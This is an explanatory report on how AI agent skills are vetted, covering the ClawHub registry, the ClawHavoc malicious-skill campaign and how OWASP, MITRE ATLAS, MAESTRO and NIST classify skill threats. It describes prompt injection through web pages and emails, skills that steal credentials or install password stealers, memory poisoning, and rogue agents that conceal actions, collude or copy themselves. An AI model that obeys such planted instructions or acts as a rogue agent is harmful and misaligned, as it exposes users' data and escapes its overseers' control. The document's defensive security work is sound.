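# How security standards and threat taxonomies are used to vet AI agent skills

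## What an agent skill is and what vetting one involves

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, with or without code, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages. Anthropic announced the skill format on 16 October 2025 for its own Claude software, and Cano Gabarda (2026) reports in *Agent Skills* that many other agents now support it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, both load skills, as does OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and often connect to their email, chats and calendars.

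Anyone can write a skill and publish it on a registry, a public site that hosts or indexes skills for installation. Examples include skills.sh and ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) reports that ClawHub held about 67,000 public skills on 31 May 2026. Vetting is any check that helps a person or program decide whether a registry should publish a skill, a user should install it or a company should keep it.

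### The parts of a skill

A skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published definition of the format, requires only one file in it, SKILL.md, which starts with a short block of metadata followed by plain-text instructions. The metadata must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Authors can also add a licence, a compatibility note (for example, that the skill needs internet access), custom data, and a list of tools for the agent to treat as pre-approved. The skill may also have separate subfolders for scripts that the agent can run, reference documents that it can read, and assets such as templates.

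The instructions have no required form. The project's own validation tool checks only the metadata and the naming rules, so a skill with instructions to post the user's passwords online would pass if its metadata and name were valid.

Most published skills contain no code. In Koc and colleagues' data, about 10% of ClawHub's skills include code files, and about 20% include bundled files of any kind.

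A formal definition helps to show what the file format leaves out. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, write a skill as six parts:

s = (A, I, C, T, π, E)

Here A is the condition under which the skill activates, I the instructions, C the constraints on where it applies, T the tools it can use, π the policy that orders its steps, and E its intended effects. The description field roughly covers A, the compatibility note covers some of C, and the tool list covers some of T. There is no field for π or E. Authors either describe the order of the steps and the intended effects in the prose or leave them out, so anyone checking whether the skill does what it should has to work both out by reading.

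### From upload to action

A skill goes through roughly these steps before it does anything:

1. The author uploads the folder. Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub checks that the author may publish under the chosen account name, validates the metadata and files, and holds the release as pending while automated security checks run on that exact copy. Users can't find or download a pending release.
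2. A user installs the skill, which puts the folder where the agent can read it.
3. At startup the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
4. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the whole of SKILL.md. The model makes this choice itself, which is why Anthropic advises authors to pay special attention to the name and description.
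5. The agent opens reference files and runs scripts as the instructions call for them.
6. It acts, with whatever access its user has given it.

A reviewer has to read beyond the description and SKILL.md, because a harmful instruction may be in a reference file that the agent opens only for certain tasks.

Nor does the agent wall off an installed skill from the rest of its powers. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing isolates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can work through accounts in which the agent is already logged in. Badhe and colleagues write the missing safeguard as a rule:

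A(x, g) = 1 ⟹ T_s ⊆ T_permitted(x)

In words, when the agent is in state x and pursuing goal g, a skill s may activate only if every tool it declares is permitted in that situation. The rule is sensible, but the file format doesn't give an agent enough information to enforce it. The tool list is experimental, and support for it varies between agents. The list also names tools to approve in advance, but doesn't limit the skill to those tools.

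### How a skill differs from a tool, a plugin and a package

People new to agent skills tend to compare them to something they already know how to secure, and each of the usual comparisons partly fits.

A skill is most similar to an MCP tool. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for an agent to connect to external tools and data. A tool takes defined inputs and returns a result, while a skill gives the agent instructions on which tools to use, in what order and for what purpose. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a non-profit's ranked list of skill risks, therefore places skills in a "behavior layer" above the tools. Badhe and colleagues add that a tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable statement of its inputs and outputs, which a developer can verify before use, but nobody can fully verify a skill before an agent invokes it.

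The tool layer and the behaviour layer above it overlap. A skill can bring its own scripts, and with shell access (the ability to run operating system commands) it can do damage without an MCP tool. MCP tools come with natural-language descriptions, which can influence an agent as a skill's text can. Koc and colleagues cite attacks in which agents treated those descriptions as instructions.

Browser and editor plugins are a good guide to how registries go wrong. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found weak vetting and developers who changed a skill's behaviour after approval. In browser stores, copies of extensions that reviewers had already caught kept appearing. But a plugin is a program that its host loads, while a skill is mostly advice to a model that can already act. ClawHub distributes both, and OpenClaw asks plugin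 authors to supply a manifest, the source repository and the exact commit (the recorded state of the code) from which they built the release. Skill authors can publish by pointing a command at a folder, and ClawHub treats the signed-in user as the owner unless the author names another.

The third comparison is with packages on npm and PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python code. Attacks on packages, such as lookalike names, malicious installers and stolen maintainer accounts, carry over to skills almost unchanged. Package security also has mature tools, but Koc and colleagues treat its literature as necessary but insufficient, because a skill's risk can also lie in its instructions, how it steers the agent between tools, the conditions that trigger it, or a gap between its stated purpose and its behaviour. Package scanners aren't designed to check any of these, and there is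 very little for them to scan in the nine in ten skills that contain no code.

### Why a skill is hard to judge

The best-known weakness of AI agents is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text as content but follows it as an instruction, against its user's wishes. The usual example is a web page with a line telling the agent to forward the user's email. An agent should never follow instructions from a web page, but it is supposed to follow those in a skill. The same instruction, such as "Send the log file to this address", may be the whole purpose of one skill and a theft in another.

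Reading a skill's code is not enough to determine whether the skill is safe. A script that uploads a file to a server is harmless until the skill's instructions point it at the user's private keys, and a scanner that checks only the script will detect only a file uploader.

Vetting also involves judging whether a skill requests too much access. A tool that deploys software needs a shell, but a recipe finder that requests the same access should worry its user. Koc and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how a skill's declared purpose fits with the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent works, and is not a property of the code. OpenClaw says ClawHub's checks similarly look for mismatches between what a skill declares and what it appears to do, such as using an API key (a password for a program) without listing it.

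A registry can compare a skill's purpose with its authority, since both are in the folder, but it can't check the user's existing setup. The programmer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta", which The Hacker News quotes from a Palo Alto Networks report on OpenClaw, describes an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A skill may openly add only one of these while the user's setup supplies the other two.

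This is why many warnings about skills are advisories, which report a property relevant to risk without claiming that the skill is malicious. For example, skills.sh's *anthropic-docs* (2026), the registry's page for a skill made of Anthropic documentation, shows a "Warn" from the security company Snyk because the material covers tools that fetch open web pages, which could carry injected instructions. The warning seems to me to describe the exposure fairly, but it is almost useless as a reason not to install a documentation skill.

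### Three places where risk can sit

Koc and colleagues divide the risk into three layers, and warn that people often confuse them.

The package layer is the skill's folder. A reviewer checks it for hidden or conflicting instructions, dangerous scripts, exposed passwords, untrusted download sources and any mismatch between the skill's purpose and its behaviour. The reviewer can do all of this without running anything.

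At the tool layer, reviewers examine delegated authority: which outside systems the skill can reach through the agent, what data can pass through them, and whether the agent can trust the tools' descriptions. A skill with no malicious intent behind it can still be dangerous if it relies on an exploitable MCP server.

The runtime layer is what the agent does when it follows the skill. Koc and colleagues cite evidence that a model's safety in text doesn't carry over to its tool calls, so to learn how the agent behaves, a reviewer generally has to run the skill in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and record what happens. ClawScan, the automated reviewer that issues ClawHub's verdicts, does not execute the skill, according to the notice ClawHub prints with its findings.

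### ClawHavoc

ClawHub had hardly any vetting in the first weeks of its popularity. The registry let anyone publish if they had an account at least one week old on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code.

*ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, includes a timeline of malicious skills. The first appeared on 27 January 2026 and posed as a trading bot. A few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

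Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, had meanwhile audited every skill on ClawHub with his own OpenClaw bot's help. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), which gave the campaign its name, reported 341 malicious skills out of 2,857 and attributed 335 of them to one operation. These skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and misspelt versions of ClawHub's own command-line program. Their documentation looked professional, and its "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program for the user to install first. On a Mac, the helper was Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that collects passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows, it was a trojan that logged keystrokes.

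The skill contained only a paragraph of text and a link, which led the user to install the malware from outside the package. The remaining six skills worked differently: two hid a backdoor inside a working market search, three offered a fake authentication tool, and one, a weather assistant, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that researchers found their first payload within minutes and that many payloads were in plain text in the opening paragraph of SKILL.md. The researchers saw no evidence that any security tool had scanned the registry.

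The published totals differ a good deal:

| Source | Malicious skills | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit |
| OpenSourceMalware, 3 February | 386 | Skills published from 31 January to 2 February, after an earlier group of 28 |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Koi's updated total, after ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills |

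Most of the gap comes from what each group counted. Koi began with the skills available at one point in time and kept scanning as the registry grew. Antiy CERT searched the historical repository, which also held packages that ClawHub had since removed. Only Koi's first figure has a clear total to divide by, which gives a rate of about 12%. Dividing Antiy's 1,184 by the 3,498 skills left on the site after the clean-up would not give a meaningful rate, because Antiy's search also covered removed packages.

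Copies inflate all the totals. OpenSourceMalware lists 28 versions of one automatic updater whose names differ only by a random suffix, and in Antiy's table two accounts published 1,067 of the 1,184 packages. The number of accounts, twelve in all, is probably a better measure of the operation than any count of packages. Researchers also had to decide whether to count packages that were suspicious only by association with malicious ones. OpenSourceMalware's list of the first 30 packages marks three as carrying no payload. Later writers sometimes overlook these differences. OWASP, for example, gives both 341 and 1,184 for the same campaign.

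ClawHub first responded by relying on user reports. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, added a button that let signed-in users report skills, with a limit of 20 active reports each. According to documentation quoted by The Hacker News, the registry would hide a skill by default after more than three people had reported it. Antiy CERT called the measures necessary but far from sufficient. This is a strong objection, since a report usually comes after somebody has installed the skill. At the time of Antiy's report, 60 malicious packages from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. By 16 February, Koi had found fake security scanners among the malicious skills.

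ClawHub has since tightened its rules. It added automated scanning, including checks by VirusTotal, which combines results from many antivirus engines, and it now holds each release until the checks finish. A user's guide on ClawHub quotes an error message with a 14-day minimum age for GitHub accounts, which suggests that the one-week minimum was raised too. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can also hide listings and ban accounts, and it asks publishers to declare the permissions their skills need.

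### Taxonomy, standard, scan, audit, certification

Registries and vendors use these words loosely, so readers can easily confuse them. The differences are easier to see in a real skill such as Clawhub Manager, which lets an agent publish, delete, search for and inspect skills on ClawHub from the command line.

A threat taxonomy classifies the ways a system can fail or an attacker can harm it. The Clawhub Manager skill can publish and delete under its user's account, a power that would probably go under "Over-Privileged Skills" in OWASP's list. Placing it in this category doesn't establish whether the power is excessive, and for a publishing tool it may well not be.

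A security standard contains requirements that someone can check. For example, it might require that a skill declare every credential it uses, or that a test script never access a live account. Clawhub Manager would either meet or fail each requirement. The Agent Skills specification is also a standard, but only for the format of skills.

More than one program has scanned the skill Clawhub Manager, and their results differ. ClawHub (2026) displays a VirusTotal report for version 1.2.0, dated 12 May, that gives the skill a "Pass" with no findings and describes it as a legitimate utility. ClawScan's review lists four findings. One is that a security test runs the real publishing script, so a user who runs the test might accidentally publish a dummy skill. Both results can be right, because VirusTotal checked for malice and ClawScan checked what the skill could do with its authority. OpenClaw's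 *Security Audits* makes the same distinction between a risk level, which measures how much power a skill has, and a status, which indicates how the user should react. A "Pass" from ClawHub means that OpenClaw found no visible issue above low risk, and OpenClaw warns users that even a good result is no guarantee.

ClawHub calls these results audits, but in the stricter sense an audit is a documented examination against stated criteria. *ClawdPwned* is an example that uses a taxonomy as its checklist. It evaluated 2,556 ClawHub skills against OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models and judged 49 of them likely malicious. An audit of Clawhub Manager would list the version, the criteria, the files the examiner read and the scripts they ran. It could establish whether the faulty test actually publishes anything. ClawScan could only raise that possibility because it did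 not run the code.

Certification goes a step further, with an assessor formally stating that a named thing met a standard at a given time. A certificate for Clawhub Manager would cover version 1.2.0 on a particular date. ClawHub gives every changed upload a new version number, so once the author published even a one-line edit, the certificate would describe a version that new users no longer install by default. ClawHub rejects "certified", "audited", "verified" and "trusted" as topics, so publishers can't give their own skills these labels in the catalogue.

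## The general threat taxonomies for AI agents

An auditor who wants stated criteria for a skill can start from several published frameworks, but these cover AI agents or AI in general, not skills in particular. OWASP ranks risks, while MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues what attackers do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent system into layers, and NIST, the US standards agency, describes how an organisation should manage AI risk. None of these frameworks sets a pass mark for a skill, so the auditor has to turn the one they choose into specific checks.

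### OWASP's ten risks

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list on 9 December 2025, says that OWASP designed the entries in response to past incidents. It names a case for six of the ten entries and gives only a description for the other four (ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09). Auth0, which sells login software, describes the list as ordered from most to least critical.

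The definitions below draw on the launch post, on Auth0's summary and on Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*.

| Code | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes the agent's goal or slips it hidden instructions |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with leaked, outdated or excessive credentials |
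| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component from a third party is harmful or becomes so |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Crafted input leads the agent to write unsafe code or run shell commands |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False or hostile content in memory changes the agent's later behaviour |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages between agents misdirect them |
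| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more harm at each one |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Polished or deceptive output persuades a person to approve something harmful |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended goals and acts on its own |

The list helps reviewers avoid overlooking a whole class of risk. Its ranking is less useful for vetting a single skill, because it covers agent applications in general. For example, memory poisoning ranks sixth, but that doesn't make a skill that only writes to memory any safer.

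The categories also overlap. ASI04 describes how a problem gets in, ASI05 describes something the agent then does, and ASI09 describes the effect on a person, so a single attack can easily fall under all three.

ASI10 is the hardest category to define. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe agents that show misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, none of which requires an attacker. Palo Alto Networks describes compromised or malicious agents that collude or copy themselves. Neither description gives a skill auditor much to check, because both concern how an agent behaves over time and the auditor has only a folder of text.

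### ASI04 and third-party components

A software supply chain is everything a product takes from somebody else. Developers of ordinary software choose most of those parts before release, but an agent can also pick up parts while it is running. Sotiropoulos and colleagues stress this difference in ASI04. Agents connect to MCP servers, and to other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol, and an attacker can poison any of these components at runtime. Their example is an exploit involving GitHub's MCP server.

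Auth0 lists third-party agents, tools and prompt templates under ASI04. A skill without code is probably closest to a prompt template, and a skill with scripts is closer to a tool.

OWASP also publishes a longer guide to agent threats, which covers the same risk as T17, Supply Chain Compromise. As OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) defines it, the harmful component may be malicious, but it may also be merely vulnerable or out of date. It can enter through models, libraries, tools, a poisoned build environment or another part of the system, and it can let an attacker steer the agent, obtain data or run code. OWASP recommends these defences:

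- digital signatures on components, and a verifiable bill of materials (a list of everything the agent contains)
- version control with peer review
- strong authentication along the supply chain
- limits on installing untrusted tools
- sandboxes for running agents
- continuous monitoring for drift or malicious behaviour
- practice attacks on the supply chain, to see whether the defences hold

An auditor who has only the skill's folder can look for a signature and a list of contents, and may find some version history. The remaining defences are up to the registry or whoever runs the agent.

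ASI04 has a more basic weakness as a label for skills: it classifies them by origin. Nearly every skill a user installs from ClawHub comes from a third party, so nearly all of them fall under ASI04 as an exposure. The label doesn't distinguish a weather assistant that steals credentials from a harmless one. An auditor needs another category for what the skill does, either from the rest of this list or from OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (AST01 to AST10).

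In the main text of the longer guide, OWASP explains that it added no new supply chain threat because its older Top 10 for language model applications already has one, but the table a few pages later includes one as T17. The explanation is probably left over from an earlier version, so an auditor who cites the guide should cite the table.

### OWASP's longer guide

The longer guide is now at version 1.1, which was released alongside the Top 10 in December 2025. It describes 17 threats, T1 to T17, and gives a set of defences for each. It is the better of the two OWASP documents for borderline findings because its definitions are narrower.

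OWASP defines tool misuse (T2) as an attacker deceiving an agent into abusing its tools while the agent stays within its authorised permissions. In privilege compromise (T3), an attacker exploits weak or misconfigured permission management. If a skill's instructions lead an agent to delete files with a shell, this is tool misuse when the user knowingly gave the agent the shell, and privilege compromise when the agent got it through a configuration error.

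The guide also includes a decision path, a series of questions about the agent that lead to the relevant threats. An early question is whether the agent relies on stored memory. If it doesn't, an auditor can skip the memory threats. In one of OWASP's memory scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until the agent's memory records chartered flights as free, and then books them without paying.

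The OWASP guide has two limits when used to vet skills. First, OWASP deliberately left out threats that aren't specific to agents and refers readers to its other lists for them, so an auditor who used only this guide could overlook an ordinary bug in a skill's script. Second, the agent's operator has to implement most of the defences. For memory poisoning, OWASP recommends validating what goes into memory, isolating sessions and keeping snapshots for a rollback. A skill's author can't supply any of these, so it makes little sense to pass or fail the skill on them.

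### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, has 16 tactics in its July 2026 release. Tactics are an attacker's aims, such as gaining initial access, staying in the system or getting data out. Techniques are the ways attackers pursue those aims, and defences are listed separately as mitigations.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 26 mitigations for the October 2025 release; by July 2026 there were at least 34 mitigations. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, worked with MITRE on an update that added 14 techniques and sub-techniques about agents. Entries in the July release have revision dates of 27 May, 30 June and 31 July, so an audit that cites ATLAS without naming the release may be hard to reproduce a month later.

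Each ATLAS technique has a maturity label that records the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red team exercise (a practice attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Readers can therefore see whether anyone has actually been attacked in a given way, and Cunningham (2026), who works at MITRE, reports that ATLAS now has a filter for these labels. OWASP's ranking has no equivalent labels and is based on expert judgement of importance.

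The entry that matters most for skills is AI Agent Tool Poisoning, in which MITRE explicitly includes agent skills. A poisoned tool is one that people trust to do something harmless, but that makes the agent do something materially different. MITRE divides the technique by where the poison is:

- **Definition and instructions.** The hostile content is in text that the model reads, such as a tool description or a skill's instruction file. MITRE labels this Demonstrated.
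- **Implementation.** The hostile content is in the code. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the user's message and silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. This is Realized.
- **Runtime response.** The tool returns results that contain instructions or false data for the agent. This is only Feasible.

Few skills contain code, so the sub-technique about instructions is usually the relevant one. MITRE created it on 31 July 2026, six months after ClawHavoc.

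MITRE also distinguishes tool poisoning from two other cases. If a benign tool fetches a hostile web page, the data is poisoned rather than the tool. If an attacker uses a skill only to package conventional malware, MITRE suggests that "malicious package" may be a better description.

The main group of ClawHavoc skills seems to fit that exception, since their instructions directed users to download an ordinary password stealer. But MITRE's entry on publishing poisoned agent tools cites an OpenSourceMalware report on malicious skills as evidence that registries may hold many such tools. Two auditors could therefore classify the same ClawHavoc skill differently and both cite MITRE. The weather assistant that sent out the agent's credentials more clearly belongs under tool poisoning.

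ATLAS is most useful when an auditor needs to reconstruct an attack or work out how one could happen. In February, MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw to techniques and diagram the order of events. MITRE also looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on and where one defence can block more than one route.

A taxonomy of adversary techniques is much less help with a skill that is careless but not hostile. An honest skill that asks for far too much access matches no technique until someone attacks it, so the auditor has to imagine an attacker and describe a possible attack. This is a useful exercise, but it produces a hypothesis about the skill, which the audit report shouldn't present as an observation.

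### MAESTRO and its seven layers

The Cloud Security Alliance published MAESTRO in February 2025. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome, and the method begins with a diagram of the system. The analyst divides the system into seven layers and considers what could go wrong in each, and between them:

1. Foundation models: the language model that does the reasoning.
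2. Data operations: what the agent stores and retrieves, and how.
3. Agent frameworks: the software that turns a model into an agent.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the machines, containers and networks on which it runs.
5. Evaluation and observability: tests, logs and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance: controls that cut across the other layers.
7. Agent ecosystem: the users, outside services and other agents that it deals with.

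OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, an older method that sorts software threats into six types, such as tampering and spoofing. OWASP chose not to base its own guide on MAESTRO, partly because a formal method can put newcomers off and partly because MAESTRO also covers traditional software and machine learning threats. OWASP still recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO.

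MAESTRO's seven layers help an auditor notice a part of the system that nobody has examined. With a skill, that part is often observability. If the agent doesn't record which skill prompted each action, an investigator will struggle to explain an incident. However, MAESTRO requires knowledge of the whole system. A company that knows its own agents can fill in every layer for a new skill, but a registry's reviewer, who has only the skill's folder, must guess or leave most layers blank.

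### The NIST framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, more than two years before Anthropic announced the skill format. The framework sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities. Map covers establishing where a system will operate and what could go wrong there. Measure covers assessing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers deciding which risks to act on and acting on them.

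These categories, such as "Measure", describe activities rather than threats like tool misuse, so the framework is a taxonomy only in a loose sense. NIST classifies attacks in a separate publication on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, which OWASP lists among its references for general threats. NIST also has separate work on standards for agents.

An auditor can use the framework to check whether a company that installs skills keeps a list of those in use, whether anybody has the authority to refuse one, and who would remove a skill after a bad report and how quickly. The framework includes risks from third-party software and data, so the company can bring skills under its existing rules for other outside components. But it gives no way to tell a hostile SKILL.md from a harmless one, so a claim that a skill "complies with" the framework is close to meaningless. The same claim about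 the company using the skill could be worth checking.

### One skill under each framework

An imaginary skill summarises unread email. It requests shell access, and the reason given in its description is to convert attachments to text. It also adds notes about important senders to the agent's memory file, which the agent rereads in later sessions. The user has never heard of the publisher, and the skill's folder contains only a SKILL.md.

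Four things about this skill deserve an auditor's attention. The table gives a reasonable filing for each, with alternatives where the definitions leave room.

| Framework | Reads outside email | Has a shell | Writes to memory | Comes from a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | ASI01 | ASI02, ASI03 or ASI05 | ASI06 | ASI04 |
| OWASP guide | T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation | T2, T3 or T11, Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | T1, Memory Poisoning | T17, Supply Chain Compromise |
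| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection | Command and Scripting Interpreter, or AI Agent Tool Invocation | Context Poisoning: Memory, or Modify AI Agent Configuration | Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool |
| MAESTRO | Data operations or foundation models | Infrastructure or agent frameworks | Data operations or agent frameworks | Agent ecosystem |
| NIST | Map: whose mail is it? | Measure: what can the shell reach? | Manage: who can undo a bad entry? | Govern: who may approve the skill? |

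(RCE in the second row stands for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on somebody else's machine.)

An auditor can also use ATLAS to put the events of an attack in order, which depends on who is attacking. If the publisher is hostile, the attack begins when they upload a poisoned skill. The user installs it, and the agent follows its instructions and sends the user's data out through a shell command or an email. If the publisher is honest, anybody who can send the user an email could be the attacker. MITRE calls this technique Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application and gives email as an example. The agent reads the hidden instruction while summarising the inbox, runs a command and perhaps saves the instruction to memory, where it can affect later sessions. Searching the skill's folder might expose a hostile publisher, but it could not expose a hostile email because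 the email doesn't exist yet at the time of the audit.

Competent auditors could disagree about nearly every column, and most of all about the shell. One could classify any harm done with it as tool misuse, because the user granted the access. Another could classify it as unexpected code execution, because the agent might write new commands based on what it finds in an email. A third could object that a summariser shouldn't need a shell at all. This objection is probably the most important, but it fits the general lists badly. Identity and Privilege Abuse is the closest of the ten categories, but its definitions concern an agent or attacker who abuses privileges, whereas this skill has only requested too many.

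The memory file causes a different kind of disagreement. OWASP's definition of memory poisoning requires malicious or false data. Saving the names of important senders is neither, so a strict auditor would record no finding, while a cautious one would record an exposure under ASI06. Under MITRE ATLAS, they could also disagree about whether the file is memory or configuration. ATLAS has one technique for tampering with an agent's memory and another for changing its configuration files, including its standing instructions. Both fit if the agent loads its memory file at the start of every session and treats the contents as instructions.

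The frameworks' publishers also seem to classify the same incident differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, writing for OWASP, give Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as their example of tool misuse. MITRE cites an Amazon security bulletin on the Amazon Q extension for programmers as an example of a supply chain attack, in which attackers compromise legitimate AI software. These are probably the same incident, which OWASP classified by what the agent did and MITRE by how the attacker got in.

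An auditor's choice of code matters little if the report also describes the finding in plain words, but it matters a great deal when somebody acts on the codes alone. A company that automatically blocks anything under ASI05 would reject the email skill on one auditor's report and accept it on the other's. Similarly, two auditors' counts of findings per category are comparable only if both followed the same rule for assigning codes, such as always recording how the attack gets in and its worst effect.

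### Whether to use several frameworks

There is a decent case for using more than one framework, because each helps with a different question and none covers all four well. An auditor might use the Top 10 as a reminder to consider memory at all, ATLAS to trace how an email could get into it, MAESTRO to ask whether a log records the change, and the NIST framework to identify who is responsible for cleaning it up.

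Common codes also make findings easier to share between organisations. For example, FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, includes an index of ASI categories, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in its AI governance framework. A bank that already uses that framework can connect an ASI06 finding to its existing controls. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks also recommends that teams consider ATLAS. It reports that, in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This is a good reason to use a common vocabulary, though it doesn't clearly justify having five of them.

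Agreement between the frameworks is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. OWASP drew on work by NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance for its taxonomy. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list a NIST researcher on the Top 10's review board, and MITRE cites OWASP pages in its entries on tool poisoning. Memory poisoning appears in several of these documents partly because their authors read each other's work.

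The main objection to cross-mapping is that it adds labels without adding tests. In the example above, the memory column has a label from every framework, but nobody has yet opened the memory file. The codes make the report look thorough, and a coverage score based on them would make it look even more so, but the auditor has learned nothing more about the skill.

The objection is right about most of that table. A few tests would settle more than all the codes do:

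- Put a harmless instruction in a test email, let the agent summarise the inbox in a sandbox, and read the memory file afterwards. Then start a new session and see whether the agent follows the instruction.
- Check whether the agent will still run shell commands without asking once it has read an email from outside.
- Take away the shell and see whether the summaries are any worse.

The email test covers ASI01 and ASI06, T1 and T6, and the matching ATLAS techniques, so filing the result under each of them only adds convenience for readers. But the check on shell commands came from MITRE's recommendation to restrict an agent's tools, or require the user's confirmation, once untrusted data has entered the model's context. An auditor who stopped at the OWASP label might not have thought to test that. A second framework is worth using when it leads to a check like this one, or when somebody who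 has to act on the report already works with its codes. Removing the shell is common sense, and it may well be the most informative of the three tests for this skill.

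## The OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10

OWASP's Agentic Skills Top 10 lists ways in which skills, or the systems around them, go wrong. One entry, AST03, covers skills that request more access than they need, such as an email summariser that requests shell access. This fault fits poorly into the general lists. OWASP rates two of the ten risks Critical, four High and four Medium.

OWASP published version 1.0 of the list on 17 August 2026, according to Adversa AI, a security company whose researchers were among the reviewers. The table follows the June edition, v0.5. The table's last column lists things for an auditor to examine, based on OWASP's advice.

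| Code | Name | Severity | Main mitigation | What an auditor would examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST01 | Malicious Skills | Critical | Signing and registry scanning | The instructions and scripts, and what the skill does in a sandbox |
| AST02 | Supply Chain Compromise | Critical | Provenance and transparency logs | Dependencies, configuration files and the publisher's account |
| AST03 | Over-Privileged Skills | High | Least-privilege manifests | Each permission against the skill's purpose |
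| AST04 | Insecure Metadata | High | Automatic checks of the declared fields | The declared fields against the code and the real publisher |
| AST05 | Unsafe Deserialization | High | Safe parsers and sandboxed loading | The program that loads the skill |
| AST06 | Weak Isolation | High | Containers and sandboxes | The agent's settings and what a skill can reach |
| AST07 | Update Drift | Medium | Fixed versions and hash checks | The installed version and how updates arrive |
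| AST08 | Poor Scanning | Medium | Scanning for behaviour and meaning | Which scanner ran, on which files and when |
| AST09 | No Governance | Medium | Inventory, audit and identity controls | The company's list of skills and its approval records |
| AST10 | Cross-Platform Reuse | Medium | A universal format and fresh validation | Security data that a skill lost in a move |

### Malicious skills and supply chain compromise

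AST01 covers skills that look legitimate but were published by an attacker to do harm. The harmful part may be a program that steals passwords, or just a sentence in SKILL.md. OWASP's examples include misspelt names, "Prerequisites" sections like those in ClawHavoc, and skills that write instructions into the agent's memory or identity file. These instructions remain after the user removes the skill, so an auditor has to check the agent's own files as well as the skill's folder.

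OWASP suggests reading SKILL.md for suspicious or disguised text, checking the signature against the publisher's known keys, and then running the skill in a sandbox while recording its file, network and process activity. This is good advice, but the accompanying sample code does much less. The sandbox example runs a shell script in a container with no network connection and no agent, so it can't show what the skill's instructions would lead an agent to do. Most published skills also have no script to run. The signature example reads only one file, so it misses any separate scripts and reference documents.

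Signing is also an odd choice as a main defence against malicious publishers, because they can sign their own malware. A valid signature shows only that the holder of a key signed the skill and that nobody has changed it since. Signing starts to help once someone has checked who owns the key, or once a registry blocks the key after the first bad report.

AST02 covers how a skill reaches its user. OWASP argues that skill registries lack the provenance controls of older package registries such as npm and PyPI. Attackers can flood a registry with uploads, take over a trusted author's account or hide harmful code in a package the skill installs. OWASP wants registries to link each skill to a verified signing identity and keep a transparency log, a public record of every publication, update and deletion. The log would let outsiders notice if somebody quietly replaced a skill.

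The entry also covers configuration files. Two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, let a hostile code repository run commands or steal API keys when a developer opened it, before any warning appeared. Neither attack needed a skill. OWASP therefore advises reviewers to treat configuration files as executable code.

For AST02, an auditor would list every package the skill installs, including those installed by other packages. Each should be pinned to a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes whenever the contents do. A requirement such as "version 2.25 or later" lets whoever publishes the next release choose the code. A skill with no code has no packages to check, so the publisher's history matters more: the age of the account, changes of signing key, and any burst of unexpected updates.
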